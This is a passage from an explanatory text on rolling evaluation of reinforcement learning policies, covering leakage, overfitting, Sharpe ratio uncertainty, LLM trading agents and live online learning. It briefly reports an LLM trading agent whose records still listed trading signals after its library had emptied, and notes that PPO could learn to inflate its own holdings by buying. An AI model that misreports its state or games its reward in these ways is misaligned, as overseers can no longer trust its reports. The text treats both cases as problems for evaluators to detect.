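In test-then-train evaluation, each new piece of data first scores the learner and then updates it. Let $\theta_{k-1}$ be the weights after the first $k-1$ pieces, and let $\bar{R}_k(\theta)$ be the average reward that a policy with weights $\theta$ earns on piece $k$. The score over $K$ pieces is

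$$S_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{R}_k(\theta_{k-1})$$

Rolling evaluation scores the policy on piece $k$ using weights trained only on earlier pieces, so the policy is never scored on data it has already trained on.

The idea comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed in 1984 that we should judge a forecasting system only by the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes that followed. The forecasts it would have issued if events had gone differently don't matter. He called this approach "prequential", combining "predictive" and "sequential".

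The principle is harder to apply in reinforcement learning because the learner's actions affect the data. A weather forecast does not change the weather, so we can compare many forecasters on the same record. Two learners that control robots will visit different states and receive different rewards, so each needs its own robot, its own turns on a shared robot, or a simulator. Learners that trade can be compared on the same historical prices if their trades would have been too small to move those prices.

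PPO produces a test-then-train curve as a by-product, because it collects each batch before training on it. The average reward of each batch is the score used in the formula, and it reflects the reward lost to exploration. If a team replays the same price history several times, only the first pass counts as a test, because by the second pass the policy has already trained on those prices.

Rolling evaluation measures a learner, meaning the starting weights, algorithm and settings together. As in walk-forward evaluation, the score combines results from successive policies. It excludes the final weights, because they come from an update after the last test.

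### Reading the curve around a shift

Average return is not enough to show that a policy adapts to change, as Run and Ding argue. They recommend reporting performance over the policy's whole lifetime, its recovery after each shift, and its dynamic regret. They also suggest varying how often shifts occur and how easily the policy can observe them.

To define these measures, let $s_k$ be the average reward per episode in window $k$, and let $s_k^*$ be the best possible average in that window. If a shift occurs just before window $m$, the curve gives four measures:

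- The drop is $s_{m-1} - s_m$.
- The time to recover is the number of windows until $s_k$ comes within a chosen distance of $s_k^*$ and stays there.
- The level reached is the average score once the curve has flattened out.
- The reward lost is the sum of $n(s_k^* - s_k)$ over the windows from $m$ onwards, where $n$ is the number of episodes in each window. This is dynamic regret, counted from the shift.

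A learner can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the best possible score after a shift is 90. One learner scores 0 in the first window and 60 in every later one. Another scores 0 in the first four windows and 90 from then on. The first learner has the higher total until the tenth window, when both reach 540, so the faster learner is better if regimes last fewer than ten windows and the slower one if they last longer.

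Some drops come from how the test is set up. Belyakov's portfolio starts each test window empty and takes about ten trading days to build up its positions. This causes a small dip at the start of every window, even if the market has not changed.

For real markets and robots, $s_k^*$ and the exact date of the shift are usually unknown, so evaluators have to compare the policy's curve with those of other policies over the same period.

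### Recovery without adaptation

A score that falls and then recovers may mean that the learner has adapted or that the environment has become easier. Suppose a delivery robot's success rate falls from 90% to 50% when rain makes the pavement slippery, then returns to 90% two days later. If the pavement has dried, a policy that learned nothing could produce the same curve. A learner may also adapt well while its score keeps falling because conditions are getting harder.

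Controls can separate these explanations, provided they run on the same windows, pay the same costs and choose their actions in the same way.

| Control | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| A frozen copy from before the shift | Whether the updates helped |
| A learner restarted from random weights | Whether earlier training helps or gets in the way |
| A simple rule | Whether the task needs a learned policy at all |
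| A policy trained on the new regime, in simulation | How much of the possible recovery the learner has achieved |

The frozen copy is the most important control for adaptation, and it needs no extra training. A team that saves every policy from a walk-forward test can also run each one on all later windows. With 22 windows, this gives 253 scores per seed instead of 22. Comparing the scores within a window shows how much performance declines as policies age.

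A policy trained on the new regime gives a useful reference level, but other policies can beat it. In *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading*, Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to trade the output of a solar plant in four electricity price zones in Denmark and Sweden. They then moved some policies to new zones. A policy from eastern Denmark needed only 30 days of data from southern Sweden to achieve 95% of the gain of a policy trained there on 480 days. But in eastern Denmark, a policy from western Denmark achieved 1.66 times the gain of the local policy without further training. A learner in eastern Denmark could therefore match the local policy and appear to have recovered fully, while still falling well short of what was possible.

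### The two-regime example in six windows

Suppose a rolling evaluation of the two-regime example has three windows of regime A followed by three of regime B, with 2,048 episodes per window. The policy follows with probability 0.95 throughout regime A. The learner makes one PPO update after each B window, using the step sizes calculated earlier, while the frozen copy makes none.

The table includes three other controls. The restarted learner begins regime B with a probability of 0.5 and updates under the same clipping rule. The simple rule follows until it has a losing window, then stays out for good. The policy trained on regime B always stays out.

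| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Learner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.76 | −0.61 | 0.09 |
| Learner restarted at the shift | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Simple rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Policy trained on B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first B window, the learner and the frozen copy have the same score because the learner has not yet trained on any data from regime B. This window can show how well the old policy generalises, but not whether the learner adapts. The first evidence of adaptation comes in the second B window, where the learner scores 0.19 more than the frozen copy. In a walk-forward test with six-month windows, a regime that lasts only four months may end before any retraining.

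The learner makes a small average profit of 0.09, all of it from regime A. In regime B it loses money in every window, averaging −0.77, when staying out would have lost nothing. The frozen copy and the policy trained on B both average 0 over the six windows, even though the frozen copy is wrong throughout regime B and the policy trained on B is perfect there.

The other controls show how poorly the learner recovers. The restarted learner averages −0.39 in regime B, which is better than the learner that keeps its old weights, so those weights hinder recovery. This comparison favours the restarted learner, because restarting at the shift requires knowing when it occurs. The simple rule does better than either learner over the six windows.

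The learner's score drops by 1.90 at the shift. Of this drop, 1.00 occurs because the best possible score falls from 1 in regime A to 0 in regime B. The remaining 0.90 occurs because the policy suits regime B less well than regime A. After three B windows, the learner has not recovered. If later updates also reach the clipping boundary, it will come within 0.1 of the best score in its eighth B window, after losing about 7,300 points.

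### Designs in four recent studies

Recent financial studies use very different window lengths. Belyakov's windows cover months or years, while some FinRL contest windows cover only days. *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (Chen and Kawashima, 2025) tested a policy that sets the weight of each of 50 trading signals, which a large language model wrote as formulas. The table gives the designs, where "days" means trading days.

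| Study | Training | Validation | Test | Test windows | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belyakov | 36 months | 6 months | 6 months | 22 | The index and two optimised portfolios |
| Abate and colleagues | 2 years before the first test | July – December 2022 only | 6 months | 4 | No intraday trading, two simple rules, imitation of ideal trades |
| Chen and Kawashima | 504 days | None | 252 days | About 10 per stock, overlapping | Buy-and-hold and a momentum rule |
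| Wang and colleagues, 2023 contest | 6 days | 2 days | 1 day | 21 | The Dow Jones index |
| Wang and colleagues, their own test | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days | More than 100 | The Dow Jones index and a minimum-variance portfolio |

Belyakov used nine random seeds, and Abate and colleagues used five. The other two studies give no measure of variation between seeds for their rolling results. None of the four studies includes a frozen copy among its baselines.

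Wang and colleagues dropped rolling windows for the 2024 and 2025 contests because repeated retraining would have taken too long and been hard to manage. Belyakov, for example, reports that one pass through all 22 windows, for one index and one seed, took between 57 and 106 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Results against simple baselines

Belyakov's policy had the highest Sharpe ratio in all seven markets tested. Its average was 1.25 after trading costs, compared with 0.70 for the best baseline in each market. This is good evidence that the whole procedure beat the chosen baselines on that measure. The comparison of drawdowns (the largest fall from a peak) is unreliable, because the policy's figures are averages over separate six-month windows, whereas buy-and-hold's figure covers all eleven years, which gives it far more time for a large fall. The 67% buy-and-hold drawdown reported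 for the S&P 500 is also about twice the index's actual worst fall in that period, about 34% in early 2020.

For the solar plant, a simple rule earned more than PPO. The plant commits to an output a day ahead and later pays for any difference, which it can reduce by trading during the day as forecasts improve. PPO gained an average of €19,900 a year per 10-megawatt plant compared with not trading during the day. A rule that traded the full change in the forecast, ignoring prices, gained €29,400. Perfect foresight would have gained €98,700. Abate and colleagues prefer PPO because the rule's results varied more and were poor in periods when forecasts were consistently too high or too low. That may justify using PPO to reduce risk, but not to increase average earnings.

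Chen and Kawashima's policy also reduced risk more than it raised returns. The table gives averages over one-year test windows.

| Stock | PPO return | Buy-and-hold return | PPO Sharpe ratio | Buy-and-hold Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4.8% | 35.7% | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| HSBC | 3.8% | −18.6% | 1.19 | −0.74 |
| Pepsi | 2.2% | 14.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Tencent | 1.0% | 28.0% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
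| Toyota | 1.0% | 17.0% | 0.89 | 0.73 |

PPO earned less than buy-and-hold on four of the five stocks, but its Sharpe ratio was clearly higher on three and about equal on one. It took very little risk, with an average volatility below 5% on every stock except HSBC.

Some of the baseline results are hard to believe. Buy-and-hold's average drawdown on HSBC was 71%, which doesn't fit an average annual volatility of 24%. The momentum rule buys or sells according to the last ten days' return, so it should change direction often. Yet its average return and volatility on Apple nearly matched buy-and-hold's, so it adds little as a second control.

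The same study included an ordinary test in which the policy trained on the first 80% of the data and traded on the rest, about 20 months. PPO returned 168% on Apple in that test, compared with an average of less than 5% per year-long window in the walk-forward test. Chen and Kawashima describe PPO's performance in the two tests as relatively consistent, which is fair for its low drawdowns but not for its returns. We can't tell from the difference in returns whether retraining helped or hurt, because the two tests used different periods and different amounts of training data.

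In the 2023 FinRL contest, the three winning teams retrained their models before each trading day and earned less than the Dow Jones index. Over the first 15 trading days, they returned between 1.1% and 3.5%, while the index returned 5.4%. Over the next six days, they returned between −0.05% and 0.04%, while the index returned 0.8%. Only one of the three teams is known to have used PPO, with several policies and a rule for switching between them. Wang and colleagues note that the contest's Sharpe ratios are wrong, so the ratios aren't evidence that the winners managed risk better.

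In Wang and colleagues' own test on the 30 Dow stocks from January 2021 to December 2023, PPO returned 63.4% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.55, compared with 19.0% and 0.47 for the index. The minimum-variance portfolio returned 13.9%, but it is not a control on the same windows, because its total and annual returns imply that it ran for only about 1.8 years, compared with 2.9 years for PPO.

### Did retraining help?

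Abate and colleagues report results for each window separately, so readers can look for recovery after a change. The training data for the first test included the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, when European electricity prices soared. In eastern Denmark, PPO's gain was close to zero in the first half of 2023 and then improved. The researchers attribute the improvement to retraining on more data from after the crisis.

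That explanation is plausible, but the market was changing too. The average price for correcting a plant's imbalance exceeded €200 per megawatt-hour during the crisis and fell to about €40 in 2024. The original policy might have done better as conditions moved further from the crisis, even without retraining. Running a frozen copy from the start of 2023 on the same four windows would show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

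In central Sweden, PPO's median gain turned negative in the first half of 2024. For a time, buyers' highest offer was above sellers' lowest asking price, which the training simulator did not allow for. The policy was frozen within each six-month window, so it could not learn from this until the next retraining. Abate and colleagues suggest faster adaptation to such events as future work.

Belyakov cites smaller losses than the index's during the market falls of late 2018, early 2020 and 2022, but these are not evidence that retraining helped. The program balances purchases and short sales at every step, regardless of what the policy has learned, so a frozen copy of the policy would have had the same protection.

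The 2025 FinRL stock contest has the opposite gap, with results for policies that were not retrained but none for retrained versions of the same policies. Its rules did not allow further training during evaluation, so models trained on data from 2013 to 2018 had to trade from 2019 to 2023. One PPO entry returned 191% over those five years, compared with 165% for the Nasdaq-100 index.

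## How can rolling evaluation give a false picture?

A test can be unfair even if it uses only later periods. Information from those periods can reach the policy by other routes, and a team can choose its settings or final policy with hindsight. Even without these errors, the test may contain too little data to separate skill from luck.

### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a policy uses information, in training or testing, that nobody would have had at the time. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) tested an extreme case by giving a trading rule each stock's next-day return. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 over 2017–2021, the period for designing strategies, and 51.5 over 2022–2025, the period held back for testing. Testing on the later period did not expose the leak because the rule had next-day returns there too. The rule also got a perfect score under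 a standard correction for trying many strategies, described below.

A Sharpe ratio that high is suspicious in itself, but a subtler leak might raise the ratio only from 0.5 to 1, which would look like a good result.

Normalising the whole data series at once is an easy mistake that gives the policy information about the future. Suppose a share price rises steadily from 100 to 300 over ten years. The ten-year mean is 200 and the standard deviation is about 58, so the policy's input on the first day is −1.7. The input is negative because the price is far below a mean it will not reach for five years. A policy can learn to buy whenever the input is negative, and it will make money in every test window of the first five years. In live use, nobody can calculate the mean of the next ten years. The program should calculate its statistics only from data available at each decision, although running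 averages have their own problems after a shift, as described earlier.

Training labels can also overlap the test window. If a regime detector is trained to predict whether the price will rise over the next 20 days, the label for the last training day covers 20 days that all fall in the test window, and the labels for the 19 days before it cover some of those days. PPO's rewards cause the same problem when a trade begins in the training window and ends in the test window. Leaving a gap between the windows removes the overlap if the gap is at least as long as the delay before a label or reward is known.

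Official statistics often change after their first release. A database that keeps only the latest version may give the policy a growth figure for March that statisticians did not settle on until the following year. The database has to store every version with its release date so that the test can use the version available on each day.

A test that includes only companies that still exist leaves out those that went bankrupt, so almost any policy that buys shares will look better than it should. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, cites an estimate that this survivorship bias adds 0.9 percentage points a year to the measured returns of mutual funds. Nguyen and Pham expect a larger effect for individual shares.

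Rolling evaluation can also mislead when a policy relies on a language model. If the model was trained on text from 2024, that text may include what happened to the shares in a 2023 test. This could affect Chen and Kawashima's PPO policy, described earlier, if the language model that wrote its trading signals was trained on text about the test years.

Gencay's remedy is to make leaks impossible to request. A language model in this system builds strategies from a fixed menu of inputs, all of which use only data up to the day of the decision, and the program carries out each trade a day later. This is safer than instructing the model not to look ahead. (The system still has some survivorship bias, because its 453 companies come from a current list.)

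A team can also test its program for leaks by replacing all the data after some date inside a test window with random numbers, then rerunning everything with the same random seed. If any decision before that date changes, the program used later data to make it. This check catches whole-series normalisation and overlapping labels, but not revised statistics or a designer's hindsight.

### Reused test windows

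Suppose a team runs a walk-forward test with 22 windows, dislikes the result, changes the entropy weight and runs the test again. After trying 20 versions, it reports the best one. Each policy trained only on data from before its test window, but the team used all 22 windows to choose among the versions. That choice in effect makes the windows part of the training data, so the best version's score is too high on average.

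Designers can make the same error without running anything. Someone who builds a trading policy in 2026 already knows that share prices crashed in March 2020 and soon recovered, and may choose inputs that would have helped the policy handle that crash well.

The most reliable remedy is to wait for new data and test on them. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, praise two researchers who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. This rules out hindsight, but six months is a very short test. A team that can't wait should at least record every version it tries, because the corrections described below depend on the number of versions.

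### Settings that fail later

A team that never looks at the test windows still has to choose settings, such as the learning rate, from a short early period. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such choices last. Researchers usually try each setting over an agent's whole run and report the best, which nobody can do with a live system. In the k-percent test, they choose settings using only the first k% of the run, then run a new agent for the full length with those settings fixed.

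The main experiments used DQN, an off-policy algorithm that learns the value of each action. In one task, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observations swapped places every 10,000 steps. Each run lasted 10 million steps and included about 1,000 swaps. Tuning on 1% of the run covered 100,000 steps and about 10 swaps. The agents learned quickly, but their performance collapsed after the tuning period. Mesbahi and colleagues tried three ways of picking the best settings, and none prevented the collapse.

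The same thing happened when the agent balanced a pole on a cart under rules that never changed, so part of the problem comes from the length of the run rather than the changing environment.

Short tuning periods favoured settings that produce good results quickly. In the catching task, tuning on 1% of the run selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on the whole run. In the pole task, the short tuning period selected random exploration on 1% of steps instead of 10%. Performance improved as the tuning period grew.

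The two-regime example involves a similar choice. If the tuning period falls entirely within regime B, a policy that follows 1% of the time earns 4 points more per 100 episodes than one that follows 5% of the time. Tuning will select the 1% policy, despite its being much slower to detect when regime A returns.

Settings tuned on a period that includes a few changes can still do poorly later. In a grid world where the rewards for some items switched between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, Mesbahi and colleagues tuned DQN on 20% of the run, which covered both versions of the rewards. The tuned agent did better than one with default settings at first, but worse over its lifetime. They also tested soft actor-critic (SAC) in a shorter run of 1 million steps, where a simulated four-legged robot had to walk and then run. Settings chosen on the early part of the walking task improved early walking,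 but the agent learned almost nothing once it had to run.

Some remedies for plasticity loss helped, but none worked in every case. Layer normalisation was the most consistent in the pole task but failed in the grid world. Pulling the weights towards their starting values worked best in the grid world but made SAC worse. Choosing settings by their worst result across random seeds tended to favour lower learning rates and more exploration.

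Mesbahi and colleagues did not test PPO, so the size of the effect for PPO is unknown, but their test would work with any algorithm. A team can also choose settings again before each window, as Belyakov did. The rolling score then includes the effect of any bad choice, if the team sets the rule for choosing in advance.

### Which version of the policy to keep

PPO produces a new policy after every batch, and a team has to decide which one to deploy. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that the final policy can be much worse than an earlier one, and they compared three common rules for choosing a policy. They trained PPO in Stable Baselines3 on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds per task, and ran each policy for 500 extra episodes to measure how good it was.

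The simplest rule for choosing a policy is to keep the last one. Another is to keep the policy with the best average training return, calculated here over the 50 most recent episodes. The third is to pause training periodically, run the current policy for five separate validation episodes, and keep the policy with the best average return in validation. Validation used about 20% as much computation as learning.

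Echevarrieta and colleagues scored each choice for accuracy, on a scale where 0 is the worst policy produced so far and 1 is the best. If the returns ranged from 0 to 4,000, a chosen policy with a return of 3,000 would score 0.75. For validation, they used a slightly harder standard that included policies PPO could have reached by using the validation time for training. They also measured efficiency, the fraction of training that had passed when a policy at least as good as the chosen one first appeared. The table counts medians over the seeds in 21 cases, from the early, middle and late phases of each task.

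| Policy kept | Median accuracy of at least 0.75 | Median efficiency of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Best in training | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Best in validation | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

All three rules therefore usually came within a quarter of the range of the best policy. The exception was the simulated ant early in training, where the last policy and the best in training both had median accuracies below 0.25. The last policy's low efficiency means PPO had often produced an equally good policy much earlier, and much of the later training added nothing.

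The choice of selection rule mattered most when training was unstable. The policy chosen by validation beat the latest policy in 66% of cases when the latest policy's return had fallen less than a quarter of the way from the best so far to the average, and in every case when it had fallen more than three-quarters of the way.

Choosing a policy by training returns was only slightly better than keeping the last one. The 50 recent episodes come from several successive policies, so their average doesn't exactly describe any single policy. The episodes also include exploration noise, and PPO has already used them to update the policy.

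These tasks were stationary, so a policy that did well in validation would also do well later. That no longer holds after a regime shift. Suppose two saved policies in the two-regime example follow with probabilities 0.95 and 0.60. In regime A they score 0.95 and 0.60, so the team selects the first. In regime B they score −0.95 and −0.60, so the selected policy loses more. Running more validation episodes in regime A would make the team more confident in the policy that does worse in regime B.

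Using only recent validation data reduces this problem but makes the scores noisier because the window is short. The candidates should also include policies saved in earlier regimes, in case one of those regimes has returned. In a rolling test, the program has to choose a policy before each test window opens. If it picks the one that did best within the window, the score again depends on hindsight.

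### How much a Sharpe ratio can prove

A policy's true Sharpe ratio is unknown, and the measured one includes luck. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues give the approximate standard error for independent, normally distributed returns. If $SR$ is the true annual Sharpe ratio, $q$ is the number of returns per year and $y$ is the number of years, it is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}}$$

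With daily returns, the second term in the numerator is tiny, so the standard error after $y$ years is about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or about 1 after one year. A worthless policy will therefore score above 1 about one year in six. After eleven years, the length of Belyakov's test, the standard error is still about 0.3.

Measuring returns every minute instead of every day would barely reduce the error in an estimated Sharpe ratio, which depends mainly on the number of years measured. Gencay calculates that a policy with a true annual ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors above zero. By the same rule, a ratio of 1.25 needs under three years and a ratio of 0.3 needs 44. A policy that makes thousands of independent trades a day can show a statistically clear gain within months, but only because small gains on each trade add up to a very high annual Sharpe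 ratio.

In a single market, the gap between Belyakov's average of 1.25 and the best baselines' 0.70 could easily be luck, since each figure would be uncertain by about 0.3. The result is more convincing because PPO came first in all seven markets. But stock markets share many crises, so seven markets provide less than seven times as much evidence as one.

Trying many strategies makes luck more likely to win. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the highest score expected from $N$ independent worthless strategies, in standard errors above zero:

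$$E[\max{}_N] \approx (1-\gamma_E)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma_E\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, $\gamma_E \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and $e \approx 2.718$. For 20 strategies the result is about 1.9.

| Length of test | Standard error of the Sharpe ratio | Expected best of 20 worthless strategies |
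|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 11 years | 0.30 | 0.57 |

A team that tries 45 independent settings on five years of data should expect the best one to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if none of them has any value. Similar settings produce similar results, so they count as fewer independent trials.

Running more random seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a single market history. Suppose market luck gives a standard error of 0.3, and results also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total standard error is then 0.42 with one seed, 0.32 with nine and 0.30 with a thousand. It cannot fall below 0.30 because every seed is tested on the same crashes and recoveries. Robot experiments differ because each new trial produces new data.

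In one of Gencay's experiments, a language model searched for trading strategies in five separate runs, and all five settled on the same kind of strategy. All five strategies made money in the four held-back years, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. But the standard error of the Sharpe ratio over four years is 0.5, so each result is less than 1.5 standard errors above zero. The agreement between runs shows that the search is repeatable, but it adds little evidence that the strategy will keep working. In another of Gencay's tests, a portfolio with random weights made 23% over nine years.

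The standard error also doesn't account for regimes that the test did not include. According to Nguyen and Pham, one trading system had reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 over three months in early 2024, when the shares it traded were rising. These ratios are more than two standard errors above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but they may just reflect a market in which buying those shares was profitable. Another system's 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers used a slightly different test period and included trading costs.

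### Correcting for the number of trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio is roughly the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the best score expected from luck, given how many strategies the team tried and how much their scores varied. A common standard is 0.95. Gencay's rule easily passed this test when it used tomorrow's returns.

Gencay had a language model compose 100 strategies. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over the five design years, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the shares. The program recorded 102 trials during the search, and the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck across that many trials was 1.21. The winner exceeded this by 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 and falls short of the standard. Over the next four years, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7%, while buying and holding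 returned 40.8%.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask a different question: how often does the setting that looks best on some of the data fall into the lower half on the rest? A backtest is a simulation of how a strategy would have done in the past. They estimate the probability as follows:

1. Collect the returns of every setting the team tried, and divide the period into 16 equal blocks.
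2. Choose 8 blocks and find the setting that did best on them.
3. Rank that setting against the others on the remaining 8 blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing 8 blocks from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these combinations in which the winner ranks below the median on the other blocks. It is near 0 if good settings stay good, and about 0.5 if past rank carries no information. In one of the paper's examples it was 0.74. The winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the blocks that selected them, but about 78% had negative ratios on the other blocks.

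*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) adapts the method to reinforcement learning by treating each combination of training settings as a trial. The method needs the results of every trial, so a team that leaves out failed trials will get a misleading estimate.

A low probability doesn't guarantee a profit, because the method compares ranks. In Gencay's search with 102 trials, the probability was only 1%, yet the winner's performance collapsed. Most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank while losing most of its advantage. In a search on a different set of funds, the estimate was 80%, and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

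*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method because its test sets are highly correlated. The 12,870 combinations reuse the same 16 blocks, so they provide far less evidence than 12,870 separate tests.

The order of the blocks is a bigger problem in a changing environment. Only one combination selects a setting on the first half of the period and tests it on the second. Nearly all the others mix early and late blocks in both the selection and test sets. If regime B replaced regime A halfway through, almost every combination would select settings using data from both regimes, which a live team could not have done before the switch. The method can therefore show that a choice of settings was probably luck, but not that a policy will adapt.

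### Past winners in new futures

Real markets have only one history, so Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented nine futures in *FORESIGHT-9*. Each runs from July 2026 to the end of 2035 and is built around a different crisis, such as a pandemic or a wave of government debt problems. The traders were language-model agents, which adapt by revising a library of trading signals and their research notes, not by PPO updates. Two agent programs, each paired with two language models, made four configurations, and each configuration ran on all nine futures, for a total of 36 runs.

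Every ten trading days, an agent could reallocate its money among 15 markets, including share indices, commodities and cryptocurrencies. To rank the agents on past performance, Luo and colleagues froze each one's strategy in July 2026 and replayed it over 2020–2026, the years in which it had learned. They compared this ranking with the results in the nine futures. The control, a rule that restored equal weights every ten trading days, returned 70.2% on average.

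| Agent program and language model | Yearly return in the replay | Rank in the replay | Median rank in the futures | Average total return in the futures | Futures in which it beat equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 21.6% | 1 | 4 | 29.7% | 0 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, GPT | 18.8% | 2 | 3 | 40.6% | 0 of 9 |
| FactorMiner, GPT | 17.2% | 3 | 1 | 77.8% | 4 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 16.1% | 4 | 2 | 49.4% | 1 of 9 |

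A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The median correlation between the replay ranking and the rankings in the futures was −0.8, and individual correlations ranged from −1.0 to +0.8. The winner of the replay came first in only one future.

With four agents, a random ordering gives −0.8 or lower one time in six, so one such result is weak evidence. The nine futures are not independent tests, because the same four configurations appear in all of them. Each configuration ran only once per future, so luck within a run could have changed the rankings. The replay was a deliberately poor test, since it scored frozen strategies on data they had learned from. The results give reason to distrust rankings from such a replay, but they don't show that a proper walk-forward ranking would fail in the same way.

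Equal weighting beat 31 of the 36 runs, and so did a rule that put more money into markets whose prices had recently varied less. Nearly every agent made money, so the agents would have looked successful without these controls.

However, the way Luo and colleagues built the simulated futures may have helped equal weighting. They fixed the prices at the end of each stage of a crisis and filled in the days between with random movements constrained to end at those prices. Restoring equal weights means selling what has risen and buying what has fallen, which pays off when price moves tend to reverse. Starting with equal weights and never trading again returned only 22.0% on average and beat just three runs. The size of the difference may not carry over to real markets.

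In one run, the agent kept earning after it had stopped adapting. AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek returned 86.3% in the energy-crisis scenario, but by the end its library of live trading signals was empty. Its records still listed signals in use, and its holdings had drifted towards equal weights. Because equal weighting returned 93.2% in that scenario, the agent's return did not reveal the failure. Luo and colleagues found it only by comparing the agent's library, stated decisions and holdings.

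PPO can fail in a similar way if its learning rate has fallen to zero or its exploration noise has disappeared. A team can check for this by recording how much each update changes the policy's action probabilities in a fixed set of states. Large changes don't prove that the policy is adapting well, so the team still needs the comparison with a frozen copy.

### Policies that change their own data

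All the tests in this section assume that the policy's actions don't affect the data. In *FORESIGHT-9*, every agent in a given future traded at the same prices, however much it bought. Replays of real price histories make the same assumption.

The simplest correction is to include trading costs. Nguyen and Pham estimate that costs of 0.1% to 0.2% for each purchase and sale can reduce the annual return of a system that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points, yet the reported returns of most systems they surveyed exclude costs. Gencay also charges for market impact, the price movement that an order causes. The charge per share grows with the square root of the order's size, so quadrupling the order doubles the charge per share. But the order does not affect the recorded prices on the following days or the behaviour of other traders.

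For example, suppose a share costs 100, and the price rises by 1 with each share the policy buys and falls by 1 with each share it sells. The policy buys ten shares at 101, 102 and so on up to 110, paying 1,055 in total. At the latest price they are worth 1,100, so the policy appears to have gained 45. When it sells them, it receives 109, then 108, and so on down to 100, for a total of 1,045, which is a loss of 10.

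A replay at a constant price of 100 would show neither the gain nor the loss. Live data can also give a false picture if the test window ends before the policy sells. PPO could even learn to keep buying, because each purchase raises the value of the shares it already holds.

Outside markets, rolling evaluation is often difficult because the records lack the outcomes of actions that weren't taken. A lender's records show whether approved applicants repaid their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A video service has data on how users responded to the videos it recommended, but not on how they would have responded to others.

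Statistical methods can fill some of these gaps if the old policy tried every action at least occasionally. Importance sampling weights each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy followed 95% of the time and the new one stays out 95% of the time. About five of every 100 recorded episodes will have a "stay out" action, each with a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Those five episodes supply 95% of the total weight, so the estimate is very noisy. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that other estimators reduce this noise but increase bias.

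Reweighting single decisions also can't detect slow changes in the environment. If a new recommendation policy would gradually change what users like, the old policy's records contain no users who have experienced that change. A simulator can include the effect only if its designers already know how users respond. Otherwise, measuring the effect requires a live trial with a comparison group that stays on the old policy.

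## What has happened when policies kept learning in live use?

Two companies have published detailed accounts of systems that kept learning from real users after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types, and Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, has described its system for matching drivers to riders. Neither company names PPO as its live algorithm, and each tested its own systems.

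| System | Algorithm named for live learning | Time between updates | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Policy gradient | 1.5 to 2 hours | Comparison with the previous model |
| Composer | None | About 5 hours | A/B test |
| Lyft matching | Online value learning | A few seconds | Switchback experiment |

An A/B test splits users at random between two versions that run at the same time. A switchback experiment turns one version on and off for everyone.

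### Cursor Tab

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If it predicts the next edit with enough confidence, it shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

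$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

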